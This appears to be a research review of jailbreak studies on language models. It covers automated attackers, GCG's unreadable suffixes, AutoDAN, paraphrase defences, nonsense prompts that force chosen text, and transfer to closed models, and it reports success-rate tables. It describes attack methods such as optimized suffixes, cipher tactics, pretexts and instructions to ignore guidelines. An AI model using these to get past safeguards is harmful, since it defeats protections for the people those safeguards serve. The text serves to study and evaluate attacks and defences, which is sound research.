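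Liu, Jiang and colleagues also claim that their attacker discovers "genuinely novel" strategies, but their evidence doesn't establish this. GPT-4o classified the prompts by choosing from 35 known tactics, so it could not have identified a new one. Their other evidence is that the trained attacker's prompts were less predictable under the model's original version, with a perplexity of 24.74 against 8.62. The lower figure is for the attacker trained alone according to the main text, but for the untrained model according to the appendix. In either case, higher perplexity is a weak sign of a new tactic, because training changes how a model writes, and an old tactic in unusual words would also raise the score.

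Human experts favour a rather different mix of tactics. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, and 19 relied on ciphers. A fluency constraint tends to exclude ciphers because language models assign enciphered text a low probability.

### Searching from an empty prompt

A language model used as the attacker has to be told what to do, and an instruction to write a jailbreak may be enough to elicit known jailbreaks. A token-by-token search needs no such instruction. In most of their FLRT experiments, Thompson and Sklar started with an empty prompt or a single random token, as Zhu and colleagues had done with AutoDAN, so FLRT is the closest thing to an independent repeat of the AutoDAN experiment.

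FLRT's score has a different attack term, which rewards a prompt when the target's replies resemble those of a copy of the same model that Thompson and Sklar had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The score also rewards low perplexity. At first this produced low-perplexity prompts that didn't read fluently. One had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B but was nonsense to a human, and others repeated the same token dozens of times. Thompson and Sklar then averaged the perplexity over several models and added a penalty for repetition, which made the prompts look more like human writing.

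When Thompson and Sklar used an objective like GCG's, which rewards a compliant opening, the search would "rediscover cheap forms of prompt injection". The prompt contained part of the desired opening, and the model tended to repeat it. This resembles the handwritten trick of telling a model how to begin its reply, but it also follows almost directly from the objective, since including words in the prompt is an easy way to make them likely in the answer. Llama-2 would often begin as intended and then refuse, which is one reason Thompson and Sklar changed the objective.

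With the new objective, Thompson and Sklar optimized a single prompt on ten requests and three open models at once. The prompt has a long, dreamlike passage about storms and distant galaxies before the request, and jumbled instructions about rewriting and formatting after it. It succeeded on 90% of new requests to Llama-2-7B, with an average perplexity of 118 across the three models. Success fell to 43% when they removed the passage before the request, and to 1% when they removed the text after the request.

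These removals test which parts of a prompt matter. Zhu and colleagues didn't run such tests on their five examples. The formatting instructions were essential, and the dreamlike passage about doubled the success rate. Both roughly match features of the AutoDAN examples, which also included odd formats and imaginary settings. This gives some support to the rediscovery claim, but it rests on one prompt, and Thompson and Sklar are openly puzzled by the dreamlike passage. They suspect that the formatting instructions reflect the formatting habits of the fine-tuned copies. If so, the instructions would again be a product of the objective.

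The starting text can also create what looks like a tactic. When Thompson and Sklar began with long strings of random tokens, patches of English, French and Japanese formed in different places and grew. The fluency term rewards text that fits its immediate neighbours, so the patches did not have to be in the same language. Anyone looking for human tactics in the finished prompt could easily mistake this mixture for deliberate language switching, though it grew out of the random starting text.

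AutoDAN needed less readable prompts to attack Llama-2-7B, with a perplexity of 769, and still succeeded only about 31% of the time. But FLRT reports a 96% success rate on the same model at a perplexity of 33, as judged by GPT-4o. That experiment left out the repetition penalty and the averaging over several models, and its prompts often repeat themselves. Low-perplexity attacks can therefore work even on a model that strongly resists jailbreaks, though not all of these prompts would pass for human writing.

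### Recall or discovery?

The main alternative to rediscovery is that the attackers reproduce jailbreaks from their training data. This doubt also applies to AutoDAN, but it is stronger for these later attackers. Models such as Mixtral, Llama-3 and Gemma were trained on large amounts of text written after jailbreak prompts had spread online, and that text probably included many examples. A role-play prompt from one of these models may therefore not be a discovery.

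Much of the evidence fits the idea that attackers recall known tactics at least as well as the idea that they discover them. PAIR succeeded mostly on early attempts, and Jailbreak-Zero needed no feedback while writing. AutoDAN-Turbo's library grew when the attacker changed but, for one attacker, did not grow when the target changed. The clearest examples of human tactics came from language models instructed to attack, while FLRT's search from an empty prompt produced fragments that are harder to name. Success rates don't help decide between recall and discovery, because a remembered tactic can work as well as a new one.

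A tactic that an attacker recalls from its training data still exposes a real vulnerability if it works, but recall makes agreement between attackers weaker evidence about the target. If five attackers trained on the same forums all produce fictional framing, that is closer to one observation than to five independent ones, and it reflects their shared training data as much as the target.

Researchers could separate the two explanations with an attacker trained only on text from before late 2022, or on later text with all discussion of jailbreaks removed. Such a model would still know about novels, actors and con artists, but the people who invented the first jailbreaks knew about them too. If it arrived at personas and fictional settings through feedback from a target, it would have rediscovered them in a meaningful sense. The main difficulty is that models from that period are weaker attackers,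 so a failure would be hard to interpret.

A cheaper experiment would give today's attackers scrambled scores. Discovering tactics requires accurate feedback, so an attacker that only recalls them should produce much the same list without it. Researchers could also plant an unusual weakness in a target, for example by training it to drop its refusals whenever a prompt mentions an invented festival. No human jailbreak would contain that trick, so an attacker could only find it by searching. The people labeling the resulting tactics should again work blind and be able to answer "none of these".

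## Do unreadable suffixes carry hidden meaning?

GCG's suffixes may carry meaning for a model even though they look like noise to people. The model could interpret a string of fragments as a request for a poem, a program or a cheerful tone, the same kind of request that appears in plain language in readable jailbreaks. If so, the tactics in AutoDAN's prompts would be more than a by-product of its fluency term, because a search without that term would have reached them too.

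The idea that unreadable suffixes carry hidden meaning combines two claims: the model gets some meaning from the string, and this meaning gets the request past refusal. The first could be true without the second. For example, a suffix might make a reply rhyme while some other property of the string prevents the refusal.

### Paraphrasing the suffixes

The best-known evidence for hidden tactics came from work on a defence. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes SemanticSmooth, which rewrites each incoming prompt several times, for instance by paraphrasing or summarizing it. The model responds to every version, and the user gets an answer or a refusal according to the majority of those responses.

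When Vicuna-13B paraphrased prompts with GCG suffixes, it often turned the gibberish into a sensible instruction. One suffix included the words "laughed" and "mathematics". The paraphrase asked for a humorous approach based on mathematical concepts, and Vicuna's reply to the original prompt had promised mathematical equations "in a humorous way".

Ji and colleagues then sorted 100 of these paraphrases by hand, using categories from earlier studies of readable jailbreaks, including the AutoDAN paper by Zhu and colleagues.

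| Heading | Paraphrases | What one example asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | 25 | A poem in the manner of Milton |
| Coding language | 23 | A mock test case for software |
| Tone change | 17 | A cheerful ending |
| Role-play | 10 | A travel-related setting |
| Language change | 8 | A reply in Korean |
| Other | 17 | Nothing, because the paraphrase dropped the suffix |

They conclude that GCG's suffixes use the same strategies as readable attacks. Their examples do overlap with AutoDAN's, including in what they lack. There is no heading for instruction overriding, and the role-play example has a setting but no character.

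The counts are not very solid. Two of the printed paraphrases ask for a poem with LaTeX, a typesetting language, but one is classified under "output format" and the other under "coding language". One of the "language change" examples asks for a reply in English, which Vicuna would have given anyway. Ji and colleagues also suggest that code is common because many of the harmful requests in their test set concern code. If so, some of the 23 reflect the requests rather than the suffixes, since Vicuna paraphrased each request and its suffix together.

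The 17 suffixes in the "other" group had jailbroken Vicuna, but its paraphrases contain no trace of them, so the paraphrases don't show what made the suffixes work.

The paraphraser may also have invented some of the meaning. A language model asked to paraphrase garbled text will tend to produce a sensible sentence, whatever the text contains. A control would be to paraphrase random strings, or suffixes that failed to jailbreak the model, and sort the results under the same headings. Without it, we can't tell whether 25 requests for an output format is more than those strings would yield.

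### Does the reply match the paraphrase?

To check that the paraphrases weren't inventions, Ji and colleagues showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk one reply from Vicuna and paraphrases of prompts that made the same harmful request with different suffixes. Each worker had to pick the paraphrase whose original prompt had produced the reply. Because the request was always the same, workers could identify the right paraphrase only from what the suffix contributed.

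Workers chose correctly 74% of the time with paraphrases, 68% with summaries and 62% with versions in which Vicuna only corrected the spelling and grammar. Guessing between two options would give 50%. If we assume that workers either recognize the match or guess, they recognized it in 48% of the paraphrase cases and guessed right in half of the other 52%. The same calculation gives 36% for summaries and 24% for the corrected versions.

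The number of options is unclear. The main text describes two, but the worked examples in the workers' instructions have three and four. With three or four options, the 74% would be more impressive and would imply recognition in 61% to 65% of cases.

The paraphrases therefore capture some of the suffixes' meaning, and the suffixes affect the replies in ways that people can recognize. But some of this meaning was clear without a paraphrase. One suffix contained the word "poem", and the reply was in verse. Another contained "OpenGL", the name of a graphics library, and the reply was a program that used it. A fourth group of workers with the raw suffixes would have shown how much the paraphrasing added, but Ji and colleagues report no such group. They also deciphered suffixes with only one model, the fairly small Vicuna-13B, which had produced the replies as well.

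### Does the paraphrase still jailbreak the model?

If a paraphrase captures what makes a suffix work, it should still get past refusal. Ji and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 paraphrases did so individually, but their tests of defences come close. They used 50 harmful requests and compared GCG with two attacks that write readable prompts, PAIR and the genetic AutoDAN of Liu, Xu and colleagues. These are the success rates, in percent, with GPT-3.5 as the judge:

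| Target model | Attack | No defence | One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | Majority vote over ten paraphrases by the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | GCG | 100 | 20 | 12 |
| Vicuna-13B | PAIR | 100 | 36 | 40 |
| Vicuna-13B | Genetic AutoDAN | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 92 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | PAIR | 86 | 30 | 48 |
| Llama-2-7B | Genetic AutoDAN | 76 | 16 | 10 |

Paraphrasing weakened GCG suffixes the most in every comparison. It also weakened readable jailbreaks, but many of them still worked when reworded, as we would expect if their success depended heavily on their meaning. For most GCG suffixes, the paraphrase removed whatever had prevented the refusal.

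The majority vote makes the drop look steeper than it would for single paraphrases. If each paraphrase of a prompt independently worked 40% of the time, at least six out of ten would work only about 17% of the time. But the vote applies equally to the readable attacks, so it can't explain why GCG did worse. The single-paraphrase column avoids the vote, but GPT-3.5 may leave the suffix out when it paraphrases, as it did in the one example that Ji and colleagues print.

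That example is informative in another way. Vicuna's own paraphrase kept a tactic: it asked for a reply in the style of a fake software project's documentation, with a humorous tone. Vicuna refused it, although it had answered the original prompt. Of the seven kinds of rewriting, only the one that replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms still worked, and it had left most of the suffix's odd symbols in place. (Changing the verbs to the past tense also left most of the symbols in place, and Vicuna refused that version, so the symbols aren't sufficient either.)

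Meaning could still play a role despite these results. A suffix could deliver an ordinary tactic in a form that safety training never covered, as Base64 seems to do for a harmful request. Vicuna would then refuse the paraphrase because its safety training covers the tactic in plain words. But the results do count against the simpler view that the paraphrase is the jailbreak and the gibberish only disguises it. In a different setting, *FlipJev* (2026) reports that suffixes that flip a decision model's answers depend on particular words in a fixed order, not on a meaning that survives rewriting.

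### Nonsense that produces a chosen text

Jailbreak suffixes always accompany a readable request, so it is hard to tell how much the model gets from the suffix alone. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) removed the request and used GCG to search for 20 tokens that, as the entire prompt, would make a model write one particular sentence word for word.

The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a benchmark of harmful text, with 200 from each. The search succeeded on Vicuna-7B for 81% of the harmful sentences, 66% of the Wikipedia ones, 40% of the headlines and 35% of the emails. On Llama-2-7B the figures were 55%, 40%, 29% and 20%. Short targets were much easier. The success rate for sentences of up to ten tokens was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B, but for those longer than 22 tokens it was below 20% and 10%.

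Cherepanova and Zou found that harmful sentences were the easiest to elicit, but this may just be because such sentences were easier to predict. The search succeeded more often on kinds of text that were more predictable to the models, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time when the targets were random strings of tokens.

Their comparison with a plain instruction is more informative. They measured how improbable each sentence was for Llama-2-7B after an instruction to repeat it and after the gibberish. The harmful sentences had the highest perplexity of the four groups after the instruction, about 12, and the lowest after the gibberish, about 1.6 (both converted from the logarithms in the paper). Llama-2's safety training seems to have made it resist a readable instruction to repeat something harmful, but not a nonsense string with the same effect. The comparison favors the gibberish because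 the search had optimized it for this score, and Vicuna did not show the same contrast.

Some of these strings contain clues to what they produce. On average, about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target sentence, but strings with more shared tokens were not noticeably more successful. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", though none of the target sentences contained those words, and strings for headlines sometimes included "news" or "title". Such words are plausibly meaningful to the model because they appeared many times next to encyclopedia entries and headlines in its training data.

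Cherepanova and Zou also found that the model's internal state after reading a successful string differs clearly from its state after reading a random one. This is weaker evidence of structure than it appears, because they looked at the state from which the model predicts its next word. That state would have to differ if the model is about to write a specific sentence instead of a reply that the question makes no sense.

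Cherepanova and Zou found that removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the successful strings, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing the punctuation broke 97%. A person's request would normally still work without a comma, so this suggests that the strings do not carry meaning in the usual way. However, Cherepanova and Zou counted a success only if the model produced the exact target sentence. A jailbreak suffix may tolerate more damage, because any compliant answer counts as a success.

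### Which tokens matter?

Fragility is also less distinctive of gibberish than it seems. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) took six open models with at most 12 billion parameters and searched for ten-token strings that would reproduce each model's continuation of an ordinary sentence. Shuffling the tokens of either the strings or the original sentences left almost no overlap with the original continuation. BLEU, which measures word overlap and has a maximum of 1, was 0.03 for the shuffled strings and 0.02 for the shuffled sentences.

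In their main experiments, on the model Pythia-6.9B, the parts of a string had different roles:

- The last token was the most important. It usually led naturally into the first word of the continuation, and Rakotonirina and colleagues could almost never replace it without changing the result completely.
- About a fifth of the tokens did nothing. The search has to fill all ten places, and some of the contents are padding.
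- Some tokens were fillers, which had to be there but could be swapped for many unrelated ones.
- Others were keywords with few substitutes, usually related in meaning. "Ireland" could become "Irish", for instance.

Changing a keyword sometimes changed the continuation in a sensible way. After one string, the model wrote about the largest city in Arizona. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" in the string with "Toronto", it wrote about the largest city in Canada. We would expect this of a meaningful word, but such neat one-word changes made up only about 3% of the replacements.

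None of these strings were jailbreaks, and the importance of the last token may not carry over to a chat, where formatting markers separate the user's message from the reply. The keywords are more relevant because they show how a prompt can be nonsense as a sentence while some of its words keep their ordinary associations.

A few keywords do not fully explain how garbled prompts work, however. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on garbled prompts that have much the same effect as readable ones. One of them, which ends with "cation of stars efect", works like an instruction to describe how stars form. Replacing individual tokens with a marker for an unknown word generally disrupted the garbled prompts more than the readable ones. This partly conflicts with the finding that many tokens are dispensable, but the tests differ. An unknown-word marker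 is unusual in a prompt and may do damage of its own, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position.

Garbled prompts can also work on models that the search never used. Melamed and colleagues optimized 100 garbled prompts on Vicuna and sent them to other models, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply answered the original prompt. It gave the top rating to 75 replies from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. A quirk of Vicuna is unlikely to explain these results, but leftover readable text could, since the search started from a sensible prompt written by GPT-4. In the stars example, a person could guess the subject too.

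### Gibberish designed to keep its meaning

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for unreadable versions of a text that a model could translate back into the original. They shuffled the text's words and inserted exclamation marks. Then they swapped tokens, using gradients from two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, to make the original text as likely as possible as the translation.

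To find out whether models understood the results, Duan and colleagues asked them ordinary questions about the unreadable texts. One set had 100 short statements about invented companies and people, which the models couldn't have known about in advance. The other had 100 simple arithmetic problems. As a control, they used the shuffled words and exclamation marks from which the search had started. The accuracies, in percent, were:

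| Model | Statements: original | Statements: shuffled | Statements: unreadable | Arithmetic: original | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in search) | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in search) | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
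| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

The five models not used in the search averaged 80% accuracy on the unreadable statements and 54% on the unreadable arithmetic, which Duan and colleagues report as 82.0% and 61.6% of the accuracy on the original texts.

The shuffled texts are the fairer comparison. Answering a question about an invented company often takes only one or two words from the text, so the same five models already got 54% with shuffled words. The unreadable versions closed about 60% of the gap between shuffled and original text for the statements, and about 45% for the arithmetic. The search therefore added something the models could use that the shuffled words did not provide, though a person would probably find the shuffled words easier to read.

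Another comparison in the paper is less fair. When Duan and colleagues kept only the most influential 70% of tokens in each arithmetic problem, Llama-3-70B got 24% right, compared with 75% for the unreadable versions. But in the printed example, a problem about starfish arms, the shortened version is missing one of the numbers, so it can't be solved. The unreadable version keeps all three numbers, along with "starfish", "seastar" and "arms".

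Duan and colleagues removed tokens from such strings one at a time and found that those from the original text generally affected the model's internal state the most. The state also moved closer to that for the original text as the model read the question, especially its key words. The model seems to pick out the familiar words and use the question to work out how they fit together. Some of the meaning therefore comes from the question, as when a question about which initiative a named company launched already supplies half of the sentence. A GCG suffix likewise comes with a request in plain English, which may help the model interpret the suffix's fragments.

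Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably contain words from the original text, and that the results were much worse when they excluded these words. The strings are therefore closer to a very noisy version of the original than to a private language, and models are better than people at filtering out the noise.

### From unreadable to meaningless

Even people can make more sense of gibberish than its appearance suggests. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at each of their gibberish strings together with its continuation and marked the tokens that seemed important. The marked tokens had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so their intuitions agreed fairly well with the model's behaviour, though knowing the continuation helped them.

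Unreadable strings can therefore carry a good deal of meaning, and the best evidence of how much comes from experiments with strings designed to preserve it. These experiments show what models can get out of noise, but not that models get a tactic out of a jailbreak suffix, because the objectives differ. Duan and colleagues rewarded a string for keeping its meaning, while GCG rewards whatever makes a compliant opening likely. That may be a word such as "poem", but it may also be a string that draws the model's attention away from the harmful request, and such a string needs no meaning.

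There is fairly good evidence that the words in a jailbreak suffix shape the style of the reply, but weak evidence that they cause the model to comply. Researchers have since translated suffixes into prose to help them transfer to other models, but a direct test could be simpler. One could paraphrase each successful suffix once, discard any paraphrase that loses the tactic, and try the rest on the model that the original suffix jailbroke, then do the same with suffixes that failed. If the two groups of paraphrases worked equally often, the tactics that Ji and colleagues counted would explain very little about why their suffixes succeeded.

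## Do readable prompts transfer better to closed models?

An attacker can't run a gradient search on a closed model such as GPT-4, because the developer keeps its weights private. The usual workaround is to optimize a prompt on an open model and send the result to the closed one. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues found that AutoDAN's readable prompts transferred far better than GCG's unreadable suffixes. But the prompts also differed in other ways, and unreadable suffixes did much better in some later tests that used other source models, better searches or more attempts.

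### The 2023 comparison

Zhu and colleagues optimized all their prompts on Vicuna-7B alone and then tried them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Azure had one filter for harmful prompts in front of each model and another for harmful replies behind it. An attack therefore had to get past the input filter, make the model comply, and get the reply past the output filter. The table gives the share of attempts, in percent, that got as far as each step:

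| Step | Target model | GCG | GCG with readability penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt passed the input filter | Both | 90.0 | 85.6 | 79.4 |
| Model complied | GPT-3.5 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 66.1 |
| Reply passed the output filter | GPT-3.5 | 12.8 | 9.4 | 58.9 |
| Model complied | GPT-4 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 29.4 |
| Reply passed the output filter | GPT-4 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 28.9 |

AutoDAN jailbroke GPT-3.5 more often than GCG did, even though the input filter blocked about twice as many of AutoDAN's prompts. Of the prompts that reached the model, 83% of AutoDAN's worked, compared with 19% of GCG's. A perplexity filter placed before everything else blocked every GCG suffix but didn't change AutoDAN's results.

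The readability penalty greatly lowered the perplexity of GCG's suffixes but made little difference to how well they transferred. They did slightly worse on GPT-3.5 and slightly better on GPT-4. If readability helps a prompt transfer, a partial improvement doesn't seem to be enough.

AutoDAN's own success rates are probably too high, because they come from phrase matching. If phrase matching overstated them in the same proportion as in the replies that people labelled, the true rates would be about 51% on GPT-3.5 and 13% on GPT-4. *Deciphering the Chaos* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reprints another team's results for AutoDAN, with GPT-4 as a strict judge. AutoDAN succeeded on 72.1% of requests to an early version of GPT-3.5 and 9.6% of requests to GPT-4, which is similar to the 13% estimate.

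The sample may also be small. All the percentages in the table are consistent with 180 attempts per method. If each suffix was tried on 20 requests, as in the human-labelled sample, each method's results come from about nine suffixes. That is few, because suffixes from separate runs of the same search can vary a great deal. Still, the gap on GPT-3.5 is too wide for the judge or chance to explain easily.

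### Where the lead shrinks or reverses

Transfer can also mean success on new requests to the same model. Zhu and colleagues measured this on three open models, first with suffixes optimized on a single request and then with suffixes optimized on 25. The table gives success rates on new requests, in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Model | No suffix | GCG, one request | AutoDAN, one request | GCG, 25 requests | AutoDAN, 25 requests |
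|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.0 | 44.0 | 77.6 | 96.4 | 88.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | 28.0 | 57.6 | 69.3 | 96.0 | 89.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 84.0 | 88.7 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 95.5 |

When optimized on one request, AutoDAN had a large lead over GCG on Vicuna and a smaller one on Guanaco, where GCG with the readability penalty (70.4%) did about as well as AutoDAN. GCG always succeeded on the request it was optimized for, so its suffixes had evidently adapted to that request. With 25 requests, GCG did better than AutoDAN on all three models.

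The Pythia results are weak evidence about jailbreaking because Pythia answered 84% of the requests without any suffix, so there was hardly any refusal to overcome. AutoDAN's rate was slightly lower, at 82.0%, and GCG with the readability penalty reached only 58.0%, so some suffixes apparently made Pythia less likely to answer.

AutoDAN seems to transfer better than GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses much more reliably. After optimization on one request, AutoDAN succeeded on 35.0% of new requests and GCG on 11.7%. However, the GCG figure appears to come from only three runs, not the ten that Zhu and colleagues describe. They report that GCG succeeded on its own request 33.3% of the time, with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, which is exactly what one success in three runs would give. They also found that optimizing AutoDAN on several requests made it worse on Llama-2, and they suspect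 a problem in their implementation.

Readable prompts therefore had the clearest advantage when the optimizer had little to learn from. Zhu and colleagues limit their claim to cases with "limited training data or a single proxy model" (the proxy is the source model). Their experiments don't show whether training on more source models would help GCG catch up on closed models, as training on more requests did on open ones.

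### What else differed?

Even with a single source model, the comparison doesn't isolate readability. Several other things could have widened or narrowed the gap:

- GCG's suffixes always had 20 tokens, while AutoDAN usually reached its best result somewhere within 50. A longer suffix has more room for instructions, so some of AutoDAN's advantage may have come from length. GCG suffixes of the same length as AutoDAN's would have tested this.
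- GCG's inventors, Zou and colleagues, had used four source models to make their suffixes transfer. A single source model makes it easier for a search to exploit quirks that other models don't share, and GCG has no readability term to hold it back.
- The number of attempts varies between studies. Zhu and colleagues appear to report the share of all attempts that worked, but others count a request as jailbroken if any of 10 or 200 attempts succeeds.
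- All 600 replies that people labelled came from AutoDAN prompts, so nobody knows how far phrase matching overstated GCG's results. The error could be larger for AutoDAN, since a fictional setting makes it easy for GPT-4 to comply only in appearance.
- Vicuna learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and both closed targets came from OpenAI. According to Li and colleagues, Zou and colleagues had found that this made Vicuna a better source model for attacking GPT-3.5. The shared background was available to both methods, so it can't explain AutoDAN's lead by itself, but the lead might be different on another company's model.

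### Translating gibberish into prose

Starting with an unreadable suffix and making it readable removes some of these differences. Li and colleagues took harmful requests with GCG-type suffixes that worked on an open model, and had a language model interpret each suffix and rewrite the whole prompt as ordinary prose. They then sent the rewritten prompts to closed models.

With Llama-3.1-8B as both the source model and the translator, the average success rate on five OpenAI models rose by 45.5 percentage points compared with the original suffix. Average perplexity fell from about 2,000 to about 14. Li and colleagues measured perplexity with Llama-2-7B, so these values aren't comparable with AutoDAN's. They conclude that translation uncovers the meaning that made the suffix work and conveys it clearly to other models.

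However, each suffix had ten translations, and Li and colleagues don't say whether the unreadable prompts also got ten attempts in this experiment. That matters a lot. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 7\%$ and ten attempts, $P$ is about 52%, so a translation that fails on 93% of attempts would still appear to jailbreak the model on about half of the requests.

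A later experiment in the same paper does control for attempts. Li and colleagues generated ten different unreadable suffixes and allowed every method at most ten queries per request. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and its own classifier as the judge. They also tested PAIR, whose attacker revises its prompt after each reply, and TAP, a related method that explores several lines of revision at once. For both, they used Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker. The success rates, in percent, were:

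| Target model | Plain request | Ten unreadable suffixes | PAIR | TAP | Translation, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.5 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 46.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.5 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 39.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.0 | 27.5 | 31.5 | 52.5 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 40.5 | 41.0 | 61.0 | 87.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 58.0 | 23.0 | 38.0 | 88.0 |
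| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.0 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 57.5 |
| Average | 9.6 | 42.6 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 81.8 |

The full method also adds a second suffix, which other researchers had optimized on several models at once, and rephrases the request before translating it. Without these additions, the average for translated prompts is 61.8%. With equal attempts, translation therefore adds about 19 points, though the 61.8% average includes two Claude models that the first experiment left out.

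Even 19 points may slightly overstate the benefit of translation, because Li and colleagues chose the suffix whose translations did best against GPT-4o mini, which is also one of the seven targets. On that model, those translations succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with an average of 53.9% across five suffixes from the same source model. Translation still clearly helped, since the worst of the five succeeded 42.5% of the time, well above the 27.5% for ten unreadable suffixes.

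The table also shows that unreadable suffixes can transfer to closed models fairly well. They beat PAIR on average and came close to TAP, although both methods could adapt to the target's replies. On Claude 3 Haiku, which refused every plain request, the suffixes succeeded more often than either method.

### Does the translator need the suffix?

The larger problem with the translation study is that the translator could have written a readable jailbreak whatever the suffix contained, much as PAIR's attacker does. It had the harmful request and the information that the target would normally refuse it. Li and colleagues report no test in which the translator received a random string or a suffix that had failed, so they don't directly measure what the suffix contributed.

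Several of their other results suggest that the translator contributed a great deal:

- Rephrasing the request before translation raised average success by 13.5 points, from 68.3% to 81.8%. This step uses no information from the suffix.
- Larger models were much better translators. Against the open model Phi-3.5-Mini, average success rose from 16.2% with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as translator to 51.5% with the 14-billion-parameter version.
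- When Li and colleagues left out the interpretation step and had the model translate directly, average success fell only from 81.8% to 76.8%.

The examples also show the translator adding content. One suffix contained a fragment that could pass for a company name, and the translator turned it into a technology firm with a business reason for the request. Another translation included an instruction to ignore the target's usual guidelines, although nothing in the suffix clearly corresponded to it. Pretexts and instructions to ignore guidelines are familiar jailbreak tactics, and the translator may have already learned them.

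The suffix made some difference. With Llama-3.1-8B as the translator and GPT-4o mini as the target in every case, average success ranged from 32.4% for suffixes from Llama-2-7B to 53.9% for suffixes from Llama-3.1-8B. We would expect much closer averages if the translator had ignored the suffix. The suffix that Li and colleagues finally chose contains several recognizable words about tone and format, which probably gave the translator more usable information.

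Li and colleagues tested one of these ideas separately by adding the translated suffix's rules about tone to an existing handwritten jailbreak template. Success rose from 92.5% to 96.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 60.5% to 73.5% on GPT-4 Turbo. This suggests that a search for unreadable text can point to a useful readable instruction. But they didn't test other style rules, which might have worked equally well.

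The study is good evidence that a readable prompt can succeed where ten unreadable suffixes fail, but weaker evidence that readability itself improves transfer, because the translation may have changed the content.

### How reliably do unreadable suffixes transfer?

GCG's reputation for transfer came from the 2023 results of Zou and colleagues. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this transfer on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They measured how much adding a suffix changed the attack success rate on each model, using Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content, as the judge.

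Meade and colleagues ran GCG three times on each of three groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used as source models. Suffixes from only some of the groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The suffixes didn't transfer to OpenChat-3.5, and the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

The three models with no gain had all gone through preference optimization, which is safety training based on comparisons between replies. Even suffixes optimized directly on one such model, Llama-2-13B, raised the attack success rate on it by an average of only 4 points, and suffixes did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, so longer searches might have found better suffixes.

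They also tested whether a model can copy another model's resistance by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B on replies from the safety-trained version. The copy looked as safe as the original, giving harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests across five sets, but GCG jailbroke it within the first few steps of the search. Vicuna also learned from another model's replies, which may help explain why it is so easy to attack. An attack's success on Vicuna is therefore a poor guide to its success on a model with thorough safety training.

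Meade and colleagues tested no readable prompts, so their results don't show that readable prompts would have transferred more reliably. Li and colleagues reprint figures suggesting that readable prompts also usually fail on Llama-2. AutoDAN's prompts succeeded on 1.9% of requests to the 7B model and 1.0% of requests to the 13B model. AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write lower-perplexity suffixes, reached 3.8% and 4.8%.

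Meade and colleagues reproduced GCG's transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, in line with the AutoDAN comparison. They give these results little weight because OpenAI could have patched its models against such suffixes without announcing it, and outsiders can't see what filters surround the models.

### What many attempts can find

Unreadable suffixes can work on a closed model even if they transfer poorly on average. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, trained a language model to write unreadable suffixes for any request. Its training examples were GCG-type suffixes that had each worked on four open models, two Vicunas and two Guanacos. The researchers tried 200 suffixes per request on OpenAI's models and counted a success only if two automated judges agreed.

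At least one suffix worked for 96% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12% to GPT-4, 18% to GPT-4o and 24% to GPT-4o mini. Adding a short compliant-sounding phrase after each suffix raised the rate on GPT-4 to 22%.

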